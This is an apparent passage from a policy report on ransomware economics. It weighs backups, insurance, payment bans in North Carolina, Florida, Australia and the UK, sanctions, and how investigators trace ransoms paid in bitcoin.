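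In the 2025 study, Meurs and colleagues estimated how each factor changed the chance of payment with the others held constant. Their estimate implies that a victim with an otherwise 50% chance of paying would have a chance below 1% with fully recoverable backups. The margin of error is wide, but even its upper end, about 18%, is a large drop. Partly recoverable backups had no clear effect, whereas the 2023 paper found that they reduced payment, so this result depends on how researchers set up the analysis.

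The records don't show why backups failed. Attackers may have deleted them, or the copies may have been corrupt, out of date or too slow to transfer. Off-site copies, which Galinkin recommended above all, are harder for an intruder to reach, but Meurs and colleagues cite an industry study in which such copies failed more often than other kinds. There is some evidence from victims who were attacked twice. Seven paid after the second attack, and most of these had networks without internal barriers, which let the attackers find and destroy the backups. Another seven recovered from the second attack without paying. At least two of them had bought better backups after the first, including copies that nobody can alter or delete.

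In the 2026 Sophos survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover it, up 12 percentage points from a year earlier. Another finding was that 48% paid the ransom and recovered data, so at least 14% must have done both, and a usable backup evidently does not always stop an organisation from paying.

The Dutch sample over-represents some kinds of victim. Victims in the response firm's files paid 52% of the time, compared with 21% of those known only to the police, so the overall payment rate depends on the mix of sources. Victims who paid a group under sanctions also had a reason to avoid the police. These problems affect the overall rate more than the difference in payment rates between victims with working backups and those whose backups failed, which is too large for a modest bias to explain.

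### Why higher demands go with more payment

The 2025 study treats an attack as six successive decisions, each of which changes which victims are left. The attacker opens a channel for talks or sets a fixed price, and the victim replies or stays silent. The attacker then decides whether to offer a discount and how large to make it. The victim pays or refuses, and finally the attacker keeps the bargain or asks for more.

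| Factor | Victim negotiates | Attacker offers a discount | Victim pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable backups | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Higher revenue | More likely | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Incident response firm | More likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| Insurance | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More days of negotiation | | More likely | Less likely |

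The text of the study also links revenue to discounts, but the full results show that chance could easily account for that link.

This filtering explains what Meurs and colleagues call the pricing paradox, in which victims pay more often when a high opening demand is followed by a discount. Attackers who set a low fixed price reach many victims who have little to lose or don't know how to buy cryptocurrency. When attackers open high, victims with working backups usually don't reply, so few of the victims who are later offered a discount have working backups.

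Of the 87 cases that the study sorts by size of discount, 62 (71%) ended in payment, compared with 24.7% of all victims. The paradox disappears within those cases, where payment fell from 81% when the opening demand was between €10,000 and €100,000 to 75% for demands up to €1 million and 60% for demands up to €10 million. Above €10 million, three of seven victims paid. In the negotiation transcripts, payment was also less common when the opening demand was larger. An attacker therefore can't raise p, the probability of payment, simply by asking for more.

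Whether the attacker offered any discount affected payment, but the size of the discount had no clear effect. This fits filtering better than the idea that a large discount makes a ransom feel like a bargain, though that psychology may play a part. In the transcripts, LockBit gave an average discount of 8% and collected from 7% of its victims, while Akira gave 22% and collected from 33%. The transcripts include only negotiations that became public, so they may not represent either group's usual business.

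In the Dutch data, victims with good backups won fewer discounts than other victims, probably because most of them never negotiated. Meurs and colleagues had expected them to win more, because they could hold out. The data therefore give little support to the idea that backups help victims bargain the ransom down.

Attackers usually supplied a working decryption key once paid, which helps sustain p. Of the 119 victims who paid, three received no key, eight received one that was late or faulty, and at least nine faced a further demand. One organisation paid €10,000, but the attacker then claimed that this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The organisation had no backups, and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery instead of paying again.

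### How insurance changes the decision

Cyber insurance can reimburse a ransom, but it can also cover lost revenue, legal costs and the specialists who rebuild a network. These benefits pull in different directions. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, reduces the victim's choice to one comparison:

highest acceptable ransom = harm from refusing − insurance paid for refusing + insurance paid for the ransom

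If refusing to pay a ransom would cost an uninsured firm $1 million, the most it would pay is $1 million. A policy that covers $800,000 of the losses from refusing, but none of the ransom, lowers that limit to $200,000. If the policy also reimburses $500,000 of any ransom, the limit rises to $700,000. If it covers the same amount whether or not the firm pays, the limit stays at $1 million.

This comparison assumes that the firm can raise the money. A firm with little cash may be unable to pay a ransom even if it wants to, and insurance can provide the funds.

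The outcome also depends on whether attackers can see the policy. If they can, the insurer in Perdikakis's model sells full cover for losses from refusing to pay, and demands fall to what the attackers could earn by selling the data elsewhere. If they can't, they guess how much to demand, and the policy does much less to lower ransoms. Insurance may then increase ransom payments by firms short of cash and leave those firms worse off than if there were no insurance market. Capping cover for ransoms restores the benefit. Meurs and colleagues similarly propose setting higher limits for business interruption than for extortion, or making policyholders pay a share of every ransom. Both proposals are milder than a ban on reimbursing ransoms.

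Attackers look for insurance policies, and ALPHV BlackCat got clients' insurance limits from the negotiator Angelo Martino. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* that the insurer Resilience advises clients to keep policy documents off their main network. This advice makes sense if the documents reveal a generous ransom limit. In the model, however, a victim would benefit from showing the attacker a policy that mainly rewarded refusing to pay.

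Perdikakis's model leaves out moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care or spend more freely because someone else bears the cost. It also gives insured and uninsured firms the same chance of a break-in, so it can't be used to test whether insurers' security requirements work.

Researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the University of Kent and two other universities interviewed insurers, brokers, lawyers, incident responders and officials for *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), which the NCSC helped to fund. They found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom. Nearly all interviewees said that insurers do not tell clients whether to pay. Many policies require the insurer's consent before the client can claim a ransom back, and insurers said they gave consent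 only as a "last resort". But policies seldom define that phrase, and one American broker had never seen an insurer refuse once the client had decided to pay.

Insurance can still help a victim avoid paying the ransom by giving it time. Cover for lost revenue makes a longer outage bearable while specialists look for other ways to recover the data. A director of one recovery firm said that delaying the decision by even a few days made payment less likely. This agrees with the Dutch finding that longer negotiations ended in payment less often, although victims who never meant to pay may also have drawn out the negotiations.

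Specialists' interests can differ from the victim's. Interviewees described at least one firm that charged a flat fee for negotiating and also took a percentage of every ransom it handled. Many of the interviewees who defended insurance earned their living from it, while several police and government interviewees believed it was encouraging ransom payments. The interviews explain how insurance could encourage or discourage payments, but they cannot measure which effect is larger.

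### Do victims with insurance pay more?

In the 2023 Dutch paper, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured victims. Mean payments were €708,000 for insured victims and €133,000 for uninsured victims. After adjusting for revenue, backups, data theft and other factors, Meurs and colleagues found no clear difference in the chance of payment, but ransoms were still about 2.8 times as large for insured victims (margin of error about 1.6 to 5 times).

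The 2025 study also found no clear effect on payment, and found that insured victims received smaller discounts. It used the same 481 attacks, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

Insurance may still affect whether victims pay, even though the 2025 analysis found no clear effect. For a victim who would otherwise have a 50% chance of paying, the estimate is consistent with insurance lowering that chance to about 12% or raising it to about 92%. The analysis also held constant whether the victim hired a response firm and whether the victim negotiated. Insurance often provides the response firm, victims with a response firm are more likely to negotiate, and those who negotiate are more likely to pay. The estimate therefore leaves out any effect that insurance has through these steps.

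The evidence that insured victims pay larger ransoms is stronger, but the cause of the difference is uncertain. It could be moral hazard, with managers accepting a higher price because the insurer is paying, or attackers who find the policy may demand more. Firms that buy insurance may also depend more on their computers than other firms of similar revenue, and would have paid more anyway. The adjustments covered revenue but not this dependence, so insured and uninsured victims are only roughly comparable. If insurance did cause the whole difference, an insured firm would be worth nearly three times as much to an attacker as a similar uninsured firm, even if both were equally likely to pay.

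### What insurers require and what their claims show

Insurers want to reduce their own losses, and paying a ransom sometimes does that. Suppose a ransom costs $400,000 and recovery without a decryption key costs $600,000. An insurer that covers both saves $200,000 if the client pays. The ransom may finance attacks on other firms, but other insurers will bear much of that cost. A broker told MacColl and colleagues that refusing to pay often costs insurers more, while several other interviewees said that larger demands had weakened the case for paying.

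This interest can still be useful. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares ransomware cover with kidnap insurance, where insurers have long managed moral hazard. MacColl and colleagues borrow the idea of "ransom discipline" from research on that market. It means refusing the outsized demands that attract more criminals, while accepting that some victims will pay.

Insurers also have an interest in making break-ins harder, which would lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. At first they carried out extensive security checks on clients, but they dropped these to compete with rivals that offered cover without conditions. Ransomware claims then rose 323% between early 2019 and late 2021, according to the broker Aon, and many of the largest American insurers began losing money on cyber insurance. Insurers responded with higher prices, narrower cover and stricter security requirements.

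Multi-factor authentication, a common safeguard, requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In the Sophos survey, 97% of victims whose attackers used stolen credentials already had it somewhere on their network. An insurer would have learned almost nothing about these firms from a yes-or-no question on an application form. In 59% of 661 cases in Sophos's own files, multi-factor authentication was missing where it mattered, often on remote-access systems, firewall controls or old applications.

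Those figures cannot show how much the safeguard lowers s, because they cover only organisations that suffered an attack. Insurers are better placed to find out, since they can compare policyholders who made claims with those who did not. But MacColl and colleagues found that insurers struggled to collect reliable data on security and on how attacks happened, and judged in 2023 that the effect of stricter requirements on the number and severity of attacks "remains to be seen".

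Recent claims data are encouraging but inconclusive. Coalition (2026), an insurer that also sells security services, reports that a record 86% of its policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 refused to pay, even though opening demands rose 47%. It credits backups and response plans. That 14% payment rate is well below the 20–27% that Coveware recorded among its clients that year, but the two companies see different victims. Policyholders may report attacks they can handle easily, whereas firms are more likely to hire a negotiator like Coveware when they are in serious trouble.

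Cowbell, another American insurer, saw average ransom payments fall by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, according to Claims Journal (2026). Its director of claims thought better-prepared clients were one of several causes. The mean payment in FinCEN's broader data also fell by about a third in 2024, so Cowbell's figures do not isolate the effect of insurance.

Discounts are an even weaker measure of insurers' success. Coalition (2026) says on a sales page that its responders negotiated ransoms down by 65% on average. But attackers who expect to haggle can raise their opening price, and a 65% discount on a $1 million demand still leaves $350,000 to pay. The discount does not show how much less the victim paid than a similar victim would have paid without the negotiator.

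Underwriting can also improve an insurer's results without making anyone safer. If an insurer turns away firms with weak security, its claims fall, but those firms remain as easy to attack as before. To show that its requirements reduced crime, an insurer would need evidence that firms improved their security to get cover and that attackers did not move to uninsured firms instead.

### What backups cannot do about stolen data

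Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen files. In 2017, two years before the Maze ransomware group opened its leak site, Laszka and colleagues noted that backups don't deter attackers who want to steal data the way they deter those who encrypt it for ransom.

Insurers now see data theft in most cases. Muncaster reports that 65% of the extortion claims Resilience handled in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half. By the end of the year, only 13% involved encryption alone. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 70% of ransomware claims involved both theft and encryption. These claims cost $302,000 on average, twice as much as claims involving encryption alone. The two insurers have different clients and may classify claims differently, but most victims in both sets of claims faced a threat that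 backups could not remove.

Better backups may have caused some of this shift. Nick Harris of the British insurance specialist Assured told Muncaster that encryption was becoming less effective as organisations improved recovery, and that theft was often a faster and less risky way to make money. Attackers would then be switching from one method of extortion to another, but they could still end up worse off, since Coveware's clients pay less often when the only threat is publication. However, the 2023 Dutch paper found that among victims who paid, those with confirmed data theft paid about 4.4 times as much as the others, after adjusting for revenue and other factors, so a fall in p can come with a rise in R.

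Fear that stolen data will be published can be enough to make a victim pay. The meat processor JBS paid $11 million in 2021 to avoid risk to its customers, although it said no data had been compromised. Claims managers told MacColl and colleagues that threats to publish were harder to assess than outages, because embarrassment and possible lawsuits are hard to put a figure on. Some interviewees thought lawyers' warnings about lawsuits and regulators made victims more likely to pay.

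Resilience's figures suggest that paying a ransom does little to prevent leaks. Between 30% and 40% of stolen data eventually leaks when the victim pays, compared with 40% to 50% when it refuses. At the midpoints, paying reduces the chance of a leak by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000 if a leak would cost $1 million. But the ranges meet at 40%, so paying may have no benefit. The comparison is also rough because victims who paid may have held more sensitive data than those who refused.

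Preventing data theft requires controls other than backups, such as limiting what each account can open and blocking large transfers out of the network. Insurers could make these a condition of cover, as they have with other controls, but only for firms that buy insurance.

### Whether insurance reaches small firms

Many firms don't buy cyber insurance. A 2023 UK government survey cited by MacColl and colleagues found that 30% of businesses had some form of cyber cover and only 7% had a dedicated policy. In the Dutch data, about one victim in five had insurance that covered ransomware.

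Smaller firms have the most to gain from the services that come with an insurance policy. Large companies told MacColl and colleagues that they already had incident responders on contract, whereas a small firm may not know whom to call. Smaller organisations are also less likely to stop an attack before encryption or extortion. In the Sophos survey, 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees did so, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

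Stricter requirements could widen this gap. A firm with no security staff may struggle to meet the conditions for cover, and if it gives up on insurance, it loses access to the insurer's responders as well as to payouts. Insurers then have the least influence over the firms that most need better backups and access controls.

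## Payment bans, sanctions and mandatory reporting

Backups lower the payment rate, p, by making it cheaper to refuse. A payment ban is meant to lower it by law. The argument for a ban is that paying a ransom may restore one organisation's files, but it also funds attacks on others and shows criminals that extortion works. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*, Debabrata Dey, who studies the economics of information systems, compares this to a paper factory that pollutes a river without having to pay for the cost it imposes on fishermen downstream.

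Paying can therefore make sense for each victim even if they would all be better off with nobody paying. A single firm that refuses barely reduces what criminals earn but bears all the losses from refusing. A ban would legally bind firms to refuse. They can't hold each other to a promise to do so, because they often hear about each other's break-ins but rarely about each other's payments.

### When a ban works better than a tax or a subsidy

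Dey and Lahiri, in *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (2025), model the problem as a game that repeats over many periods. In each period criminals break into some of the firms. A victim can pay the ransom, or refuse and suffer a larger loss from disruption and recovery. Every payment raises all firms' chances of a break-in during the next period. If attackers charge a fixed ransom and some victims would otherwise pay, a ban lowers the firms' total costs when:

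loss from refusing < ransom ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is the number of extra break-ins across all firms that one payment causes in the next period, discounted slightly because those losses come later.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, the ransom is $100,000 and a is 0.5. A firm that pays raises its own chance of a break-in by only 0.05 percentage points, which adds $50 to its expected costs, so it pays whenever refusing would cost more than about $100,050. Across the group, the payment causes half a break-in on average, the ransom from that causes another quarter, and so on. These add up to one extra break-in and one extra ransom, so the payment costs the group $200,000 in total. If refusing would cost each victim $150,000, they would all pay, even though all the firms would be better off under a ban. If refusing would cost $300,000, a ban would do more harm than good.

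Whether a ban would help depends heavily on a, which no one has measured. If a were 0.1, a ban would help only when refusing cost less than about $111,000. Some victims that refused have spent far more than that. Skertic (2021), in *Cybersecurity Legislation and Ransomware Attacks in the United States, 2015-2019*, reports that Atlanta refused to pay $51,000 and spent around $17 million on recovery, while Baltimore refused to pay about $76,000 and spent an estimated $18.2 million. These bills probably include repairs and upgrades that the cities would have needed even if they had paid. The town of Colonie, New York, recovered more easily after refusing a $400,000 demand. It reset its 500 computers from backups in about two weeks, having spent around $50,000 on a backup system three years earlier.

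The result changes if attackers adjust the ransom to the victim. An attacker who knows what refusing would cost the victim can demand almost that much. Victims then lose little under a ban, and Dey and Lahiri prove that in their model a ban always lowers total costs in this case. Real attackers seem to fall between these cases. Atlanta's attackers demanded a tiny fraction of what the city lost, whereas in the Dutch records attackers negotiated with victims who looked able to pay more.

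| Policy | Attackers charge a fixed ransom | Attackers adjust the ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Helps unless refusing costs far more than paying | Lowers total costs |
| Tax on ransoms, or subsidy for refusing | Can stop payments if large enough | Attackers can lower their demands so that victims still pay |

If the ransom is fixed, a tax on payment can deter victims from paying, as a ban would. A 60% tax would raise the cost of paying a $100,000 ransom to $160,000, so a firm that would lose $150,000 by refusing would refuse. A hospital that would lose $5 million could still pay. But attackers could cut the demand to $90,000, or $144,000 with the tax, and the firm would then pay. A subsidy for refusing has the same weakness. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* warns that lowering demands in this way could even make victims more willing to pay. Attackers could not get around a ban by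 lowering the demand, because law-abiding victims could not pay any amount.

Dey and Lahiri were less favourable to bans in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021), which used an earlier version of the model with two firms and a fixed ransom. They called a complete ban a possible "overkill" and preferred a combination of ransom taxes and aid for firms that refused to pay. They also thought governments might reasonably do nothing, because more attacks would push firms to buy better backups. The later paper's case for prohibition therefore depends largely on attackers setting their prices strategically.

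### What a ban needs in order to deter

The model assumes that every firm obeys the ban. In practice, enough victims must obey it to make attacks unprofitable. In the base case of the profit equation, attacks on a victim worth $400,000 break even at a payment rate of about 3%. The current rate is 15%, so a ban would have to stop nearly four in five payments. Attacks on victims worth about $89,000 are already close to breaking even, so a small drop in payments would make them unprofitable.

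For the ban to deter attackers, they also need to know which victims it covers. If it covers one victim in ten and all of them obey, but attackers can't tell them apart from the rest, the payment rate falls from 15% to 13.5%. The expected profit from an attempt on a $400,000 victim then falls from $7,000 to $6,100, so attackers carry on, and the covered organisations suffer as many attacks as before. If attackers can recognise the covered organisations, they expect to lose $2,000 on each attempt against one, which gives them good reason to choose other victims.

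A payment ban can deter attackers only if they choose their targets. In early 2025 RUSI held a workshop for 38 people, mostly senior industry figures, along with regulators and officials. Some doubted that a British ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't single out the UK (Zorz, 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). British victims are also probably less than a tenth of the world total, so a British ban would take little from the gangs' income.

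The objection that attackers are opportunistic is weaker than it looks, because access brokers already look up a company's revenue before reselling access to its network and could just as easily check whether the victim is a school. An affiliate who learns that the victim is a school only after breaking in has less reason to stop, having already spent much of the money and effort the attack requires.

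A bigger problem is that any one country has only a small share of the victims. If a country has 5% of the world's victims and attackers ignore its ban, it gets only about 5% of the benefit when one of its victims refuses to pay. In the example with a $100,000 ransom and a = 0.5, a worldwide ban would be worthwhile if refusing cost less than $200,000, but a national ban would be worthwhile to that country only if refusing cost less than about $105,000. The country would gain much more if attackers noticed the ban and avoided its organisations.

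### The rules so far

| | North Carolina | Florida | Australia | UK plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2021 | July 2022 | May 2025 | Announced December 2026 |
| Who may not pay | State and local government, including schools and universities | State agencies, counties and municipalities | No general ban | Public bodies and critical infrastructure operators |
| Who must report | The same bodies | The same bodies | Larger businesses and critical infrastructure operators that pay | Medium and large organisations that suffer an attack |
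| Deadline | Immediately | 12 hours | 72 hours after paying | 72 hours after discovery, and again after 28 days |

North Carolina's law also forbids public bodies to "otherwise communicate with" the attackers (North Carolina Statutes, *State entities and ransomware payments*), so officials can't negotiate to gain time or find out what the criminals stole. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) quotes a state official saying the ban had no exceptions.

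The same statute describes the attacker as someone who encrypts data and then offers to decrypt it for a ransom. Workplace Privacy Report's *North Carolina Prohibits Public Sector Entities from Paying Ransom* (2022) notes that this makes it unclear how the statute applies to attackers who also threaten to publish stolen files. Read literally, the wording excludes data-theft extortion. That gap matters more now than in 2021 because many attackers no longer encrypt anything.

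*Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms* (Dissent, 2022) reports that Florida's governor signed the state's ban on 24 June 2022 and that it took effect a week later. The law does not cover schools, and StateScoop reports that one lawyer considered this sensible, given the services schools provide and the data they hold on children.

Australia lets businesses pay ransoms but requires some of them to tell the government within 72 hours of paying, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting*. This applies to businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million and to operators of critical infrastructure. The Record reported that the turnover threshold was expected to cover only the top 6.5% of registered businesses, which account for about half of the country's economy.

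In the first eight months of Australia's reporting rule, businesses reported 75 payments and critical infrastructure operators reported 19, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). That is 94 payments, or about 12 a month. These figures can't be used to calculate a payment rate, because victims that refuse to pay don't have to report. They are also a poor guide to trends so far, because the department expects more reports as businesses become familiar with the rule, and it began to put more weight on enforcement only in January 2026. The maximum fine is A$19,800, which is small compared with the ransoms that large companies pay.

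The Australian government could learn more from these reports than it has made public. The law restricts the use of information about individual payments. The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025) argues that the government should publish findings that don't identify victims, so that other defenders can put resources where they are most needed.

The UK announced a plan on 3 December 2026 to ban some organisations from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) says the ban will apply to hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Zorz, citing the BBC, adds that it will cover data-theft extortion and that organisations that break it will face penalties, including fines. The government intends to set out the measures in a National Cyber Action Plan and put them into law through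 a National Security Bill, but had published neither as of 5 December 2026.

UK officials originally proposed that every victim report attacks, and that victims outside the ban notify the government before paying. Under the current plan, only medium and large organisations will have to report, and they will disclose payments after making them (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The rule should still produce better data than Australia's, because it covers attacks that end without payment.

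The government will tell infrastructure operators whether the ban covers them but won't publish the full list, for security reasons. Attackers can recognise a hospital or a council without a list, but they may not know whether a particular logistics or software company counts as critical infrastructure. For such companies, the ban may reduce payments without deterring attacks. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no reply.

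### Attacks and payments in the two states

In the first half of 2022, ransomware hit two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and one state agency in North Carolina. Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that none of the ten paid. The state had counted 17 attacks in 2020, its peak year, and fewer in 2021. At the pace of the first six months, the total for 2022 would have been 20.

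These numbers don't show whether the ban deterred attackers. Attacks were rising across the country, and the law that banned payments also required public bodies to report attacks, which could have raised the count. Jim Weaver, the state's chief information officer, expected the ban to deter attackers eventually but said it was too early to tell.

The strength of the evidence from the ten refusals depends on how many of the victims would have paid without the ban. Ten refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if half of such victims normally pay, but about one time in five if 15% do. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record in 2022 that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. But Sophos found in its 2026 survey that 72% of state and local government organisations with encrypted data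 paid, the highest share of any sector, compared with 48% overall.

The Sophos figure comes from 17 countries, so it doesn't measure compliance in North Carolina or Florida. If it is roughly right, a ban that public bodies obeyed would prevent many payments. But officials who broke such a law would be unlikely to admit it to the state or in a survey.

There seem to be no comparable published counts for Florida, and no sound before-and-after study of either ban. Soon after the laws passed, CPO Magazine noted that there were very few real-world tests of whether bans reduce attacks.

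Brett Callow, a ransomware specialist at the security company Emsisoft, told The Record that gangs had a reason to keep attacking states with bans, because other states would copy the law if the attacks stopped. But each gang would spend effort on attacks that earned it nothing, while all gangs would benefit from fewer bans. Gangs that compete for affiliates may find this as hard to sustain as victims find it to refuse ransoms together.

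Researchers might use differences between states, as Skertic did. He compared the number of ransomware attacks on state and local institutions between 2015 and 2019 with the cybersecurity laws each state had passed. States with more laws on data breaches had fewer attacks, but laws on security training had no relationship with the number of attacks. He suggests that having to disclose a breach damages an institution's reputation, which encourages it to improve its security. If so, public disclosure could lower s, the chance that a break-in succeeds, while confidential reports to a government agency would put less pressure on victims. His data end before the payment bans began, and states that pass cybersecurity laws may differ in other ways that affect attacks.

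A convincing study would compare public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with similar bodies in states without bans, before and after the laws took effect. It would count attacks, payments and service outages, and check whether attackers had moved to private firms. Schools allow a further comparison, because North Carolina's ban covers them and Florida's does not. If bans deter attackers, attacks on schools should fall in North Carolina relative to Florida.

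North Carolina alone has too few attacks to show whether a payment ban reduces them. Chance could move a yearly count of 17 by about eight in either direction. To detect a fall of a quarter reliably, researchers would need about 220 attacks in the period before the ban, or about 13 years of records at that rate. The British plan could provide a better test if mandatory reporting started well before the ban, to provide a baseline.

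### Italy's freeze on kidnap families' assets

A 1991 Italian law froze the assets of kidnap victims' families to stop them paying ransoms. Most of the decline in kidnappings came before the law, though supporters of payment bans often cite it because kidnappings later became rare. *What is Old is New Again* (Lesmes and Liska, 2024) traces reported cases using figures from the Italian political scientists Cristina Barbieri and Vittorio Mete.

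| Year | Reported kidnappings |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 73 |
| 1990 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1991 | 12 |
| 1992 | Back to the 1990 level |
| 1993 | Higher than in 1992 |

By the year before the law, the number of cases had already fallen more than 85% from its peak, though cases tapered off only after 1994. So few were left that the later changes can't show whether the freeze sped up the decline.

Barbieri and Mete suggest that the ban influenced crime groups' decisions to give up kidnapping, but the drug trade had also become a more convenient source of money. Kidnapping drew police attention too, and in the early 1970s the Sicilian mafia had forbidden its own members to kidnap people because it wanted to keep the police away from Sicily.

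Some families kept paying through illicit channels, and the government could not know how many ransoms criminals collected. Families that planned to pay secretly also had a reason not to report the kidnapping, so reported cases could have fallen faster than actual ones.

Colombia had a similar problem with hidden payments. It banned kidnap ransoms in 1993, but a high court soon struck down the measure. In 2011 the government threatened to restrict the business of multinational companies that paid for kidnapped employees. This followed reports that the energy company Talisman had agreed to pay rebels about $2.6 million for 23 employees. Lesmes and Liska argue that people who kept paying stopped telling the authorities and relied on private negotiators instead.

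Kidnapping should also be easier to make unprofitable than ransomware. Kidnappers have to hide, guard and feed each hostage, so the cost of an attempt, c, is high and a moderate fall in payments can wipe out the profit. A ransomware attack costs far less, so a ban has to push the payment rate much lower. Italy's freeze was also stronger than the threat of a fine, because it tried to take away the means to pay.

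### When sanctions make a payment illegal

Sanctions already prohibit some ransom payments. No general US law stops a company from paying a ransom, but federal sanctions prohibit payments to people and groups the Treasury has listed. British law also forbids payments that breach sanctions, and the Cabinet Office says the UK has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Governments also sanction exchanges and hosting firms, which raises criminals' costs rather than directly restricting victims.

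Sanctions on a criminal group should lower p for that group while leaving victims free to pay other groups. But a victim usually sees only a brand name and a wallet address, neither of which proves who will receive the money. An affiliate can switch to another group's software, and a sanctioned leader can start a new brand. Cautious victims may refuse to pay whenever they suspect a link to a sanctioned person, while others may pay anyway and avoid the police afterwards.

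Little is known about enforcement. Martin reports that the British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions in 2026, and that there are questions about how effective the sanctions are. One investigation is weak evidence that victims who pay face much risk. Sanctions may still deter some payments, though, since a victim that refuses to pay for fear of breaking the law creates no case to investigate.

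The UK's earlier proposal would have partly addressed this problem. Victims outside the ban would have told officials that they intended to pay, and officials could have blocked payments that breached sanctions. Under the new plan, officials may still learn of an attack before the victim pays, because the 72-hour deadline starts when the attack is discovered. But the plan includes no procedure for checking the payment first. A report made after payment can help investigators trace the money but cannot stop it from reaching the criminals.

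### Hospitals, hidden payments and small firms

A ban could take away a hospital's quickest way to restore its systems when patients are in danger. In a newspaper story that Government Technology republished, Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consulting firm in North Carolina, predicted that officials would quickly break the state's ban if an attack disabled a local 911 centre. Galinkin, who concluded from a model that the payment rate is the best target for defenders, warned in the same story that victims could lose data permanently unless the state also invested in backups and stronger systems.

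Dey and Lahiri's model gives this objection some support. When a few firms would lose much more than others by refusing a fixed ransom, the best policy may be to ban payments but exempt those firms. The British plan does nearly the opposite, since it covers hospitals and power stations but leaves most private companies free to pay. The counterargument is that exempting the most vulnerable organisations would make them the most attractive targets. Pennsylvania legislators sought a compromise in a bill that allowed payment after the governor declared a disaster, but this exception could reward attackers for causing more damage.

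Practical help is a better answer. North Carolina can send victims a team that includes the National Guard, although Weaver said recovery could take weeks. The British government has promised £90 million alongside its ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban won't cover. Its separate £154 million budget for cyber defences may help hospitals and councils, but a ban will be hard to justify if they can't recover quickly without paying.

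Liska told The Record about a different problem with payment bans. A school could get around a ban by paying the ransom through an incident response firm and recording it as part of the firm's monthly fee. The criminals would have proof of the payment, so they could extort the school again by threatening to reveal it.

Public bodies are probably less likely to hide payments than private firms, because auditors examine their accounts and officials gain little personally by breaking the law. The danger of a second extortion is also a reason not to pay. The size of the fine matters more for a private infrastructure operator. If paying would save it $500,000 and the chance of discovery were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the saving. Mandatory reporting of attacks raises the chance of discovery, because investigators know where to look.

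Attackers may also move from organisations that are banned from paying to smaller firms that can still pay. A group that has no other victims to attack can't do this, so a ban reduces its income. If a group is instead limited by time, it can switch to other victims, but they will probably be less profitable, or it would have attacked them first. Suppose such a group makes ten attempts a month and its expected profit per attempt falls from $7,000 to $5,000. Its monthly profit falls from $70,000 to $50,000, but it still makes ten attempts, and the harm moves to different victims.

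The £90 million could help small firms withstand such a shift, but the government might struggle to detect it. Small businesses won't have to report attacks, and only a little over 300 organisations voluntarily reported ransomware through the UK's Report Fraud service in the past year. If attackers moved from councils to small firms, official figures could show a fall in ransomware while the total number of attacks stayed the same.

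## Tracing and seizing cryptocurrency

Investigators can trace a ransom after the victim has paid it. The share lost after payment, l, rises if police recover part of the ransom or launderers charge more to handle it. Tracing can also identify the people involved, which raises F, the expected cost of punishment. Police can recover money without identifying the criminal, or the reverse, so each effect needs its own evidence.

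### How investigators follow a ransom

Bitcoins are held at addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create for free without giving a name. Whoever holds an address's private key, a secret number that works like a password, can spend its coins. A public ledger called the blockchain records every transfer. An investigator who has the address from a ransom note can therefore see how much arrived, when, and where it went next, but not who owns any of the addresses.

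The next step is to work out which addresses have the same owner. Suppose one transaction spends three bitcoins from one address and two from another. The sender needed both private keys, so the two addresses probably belong to the same person or business. Repeating this inference across the whole ledger groups addresses into clusters. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) used clusters to estimate the income of many types of ransomware and treated the result as a lower bound.

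Investigators then attach names to the clusters, for example by paying a service and watching where the money goes. *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks* (Krebs, 2024) reports that blockchain analyst Richard Sanders did this with 122 services that sell to cybercriminals. The trail is most useful when it reaches a business that checks its customers' identities, such as a large exchange, because police can then ask who owns the account.

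The largest public study of ransom payments starts from the victim's side. Negotiators have less reason to hide where a ransom came from than criminals have to hide where it goes. Cable and colleagues found that two closely linked clusters of addresses, probably run by one negotiator, supplied 41% of the payments to ransomware-as-a-service groups in an existing public dataset. They then searched the clusters' other transactions for addresses that had received at least one bitcoin, had no more than five incoming payments, and had sent money to known ransomware addresses or to addresses close to them.

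| Source of the addresses | Addresses | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public dataset | 292 | $240m |
| The negotiator's clusters | 465 | $401m |
| Wider search from the known payments | 256 | $276m |
| Total | 1,013 | $917m |

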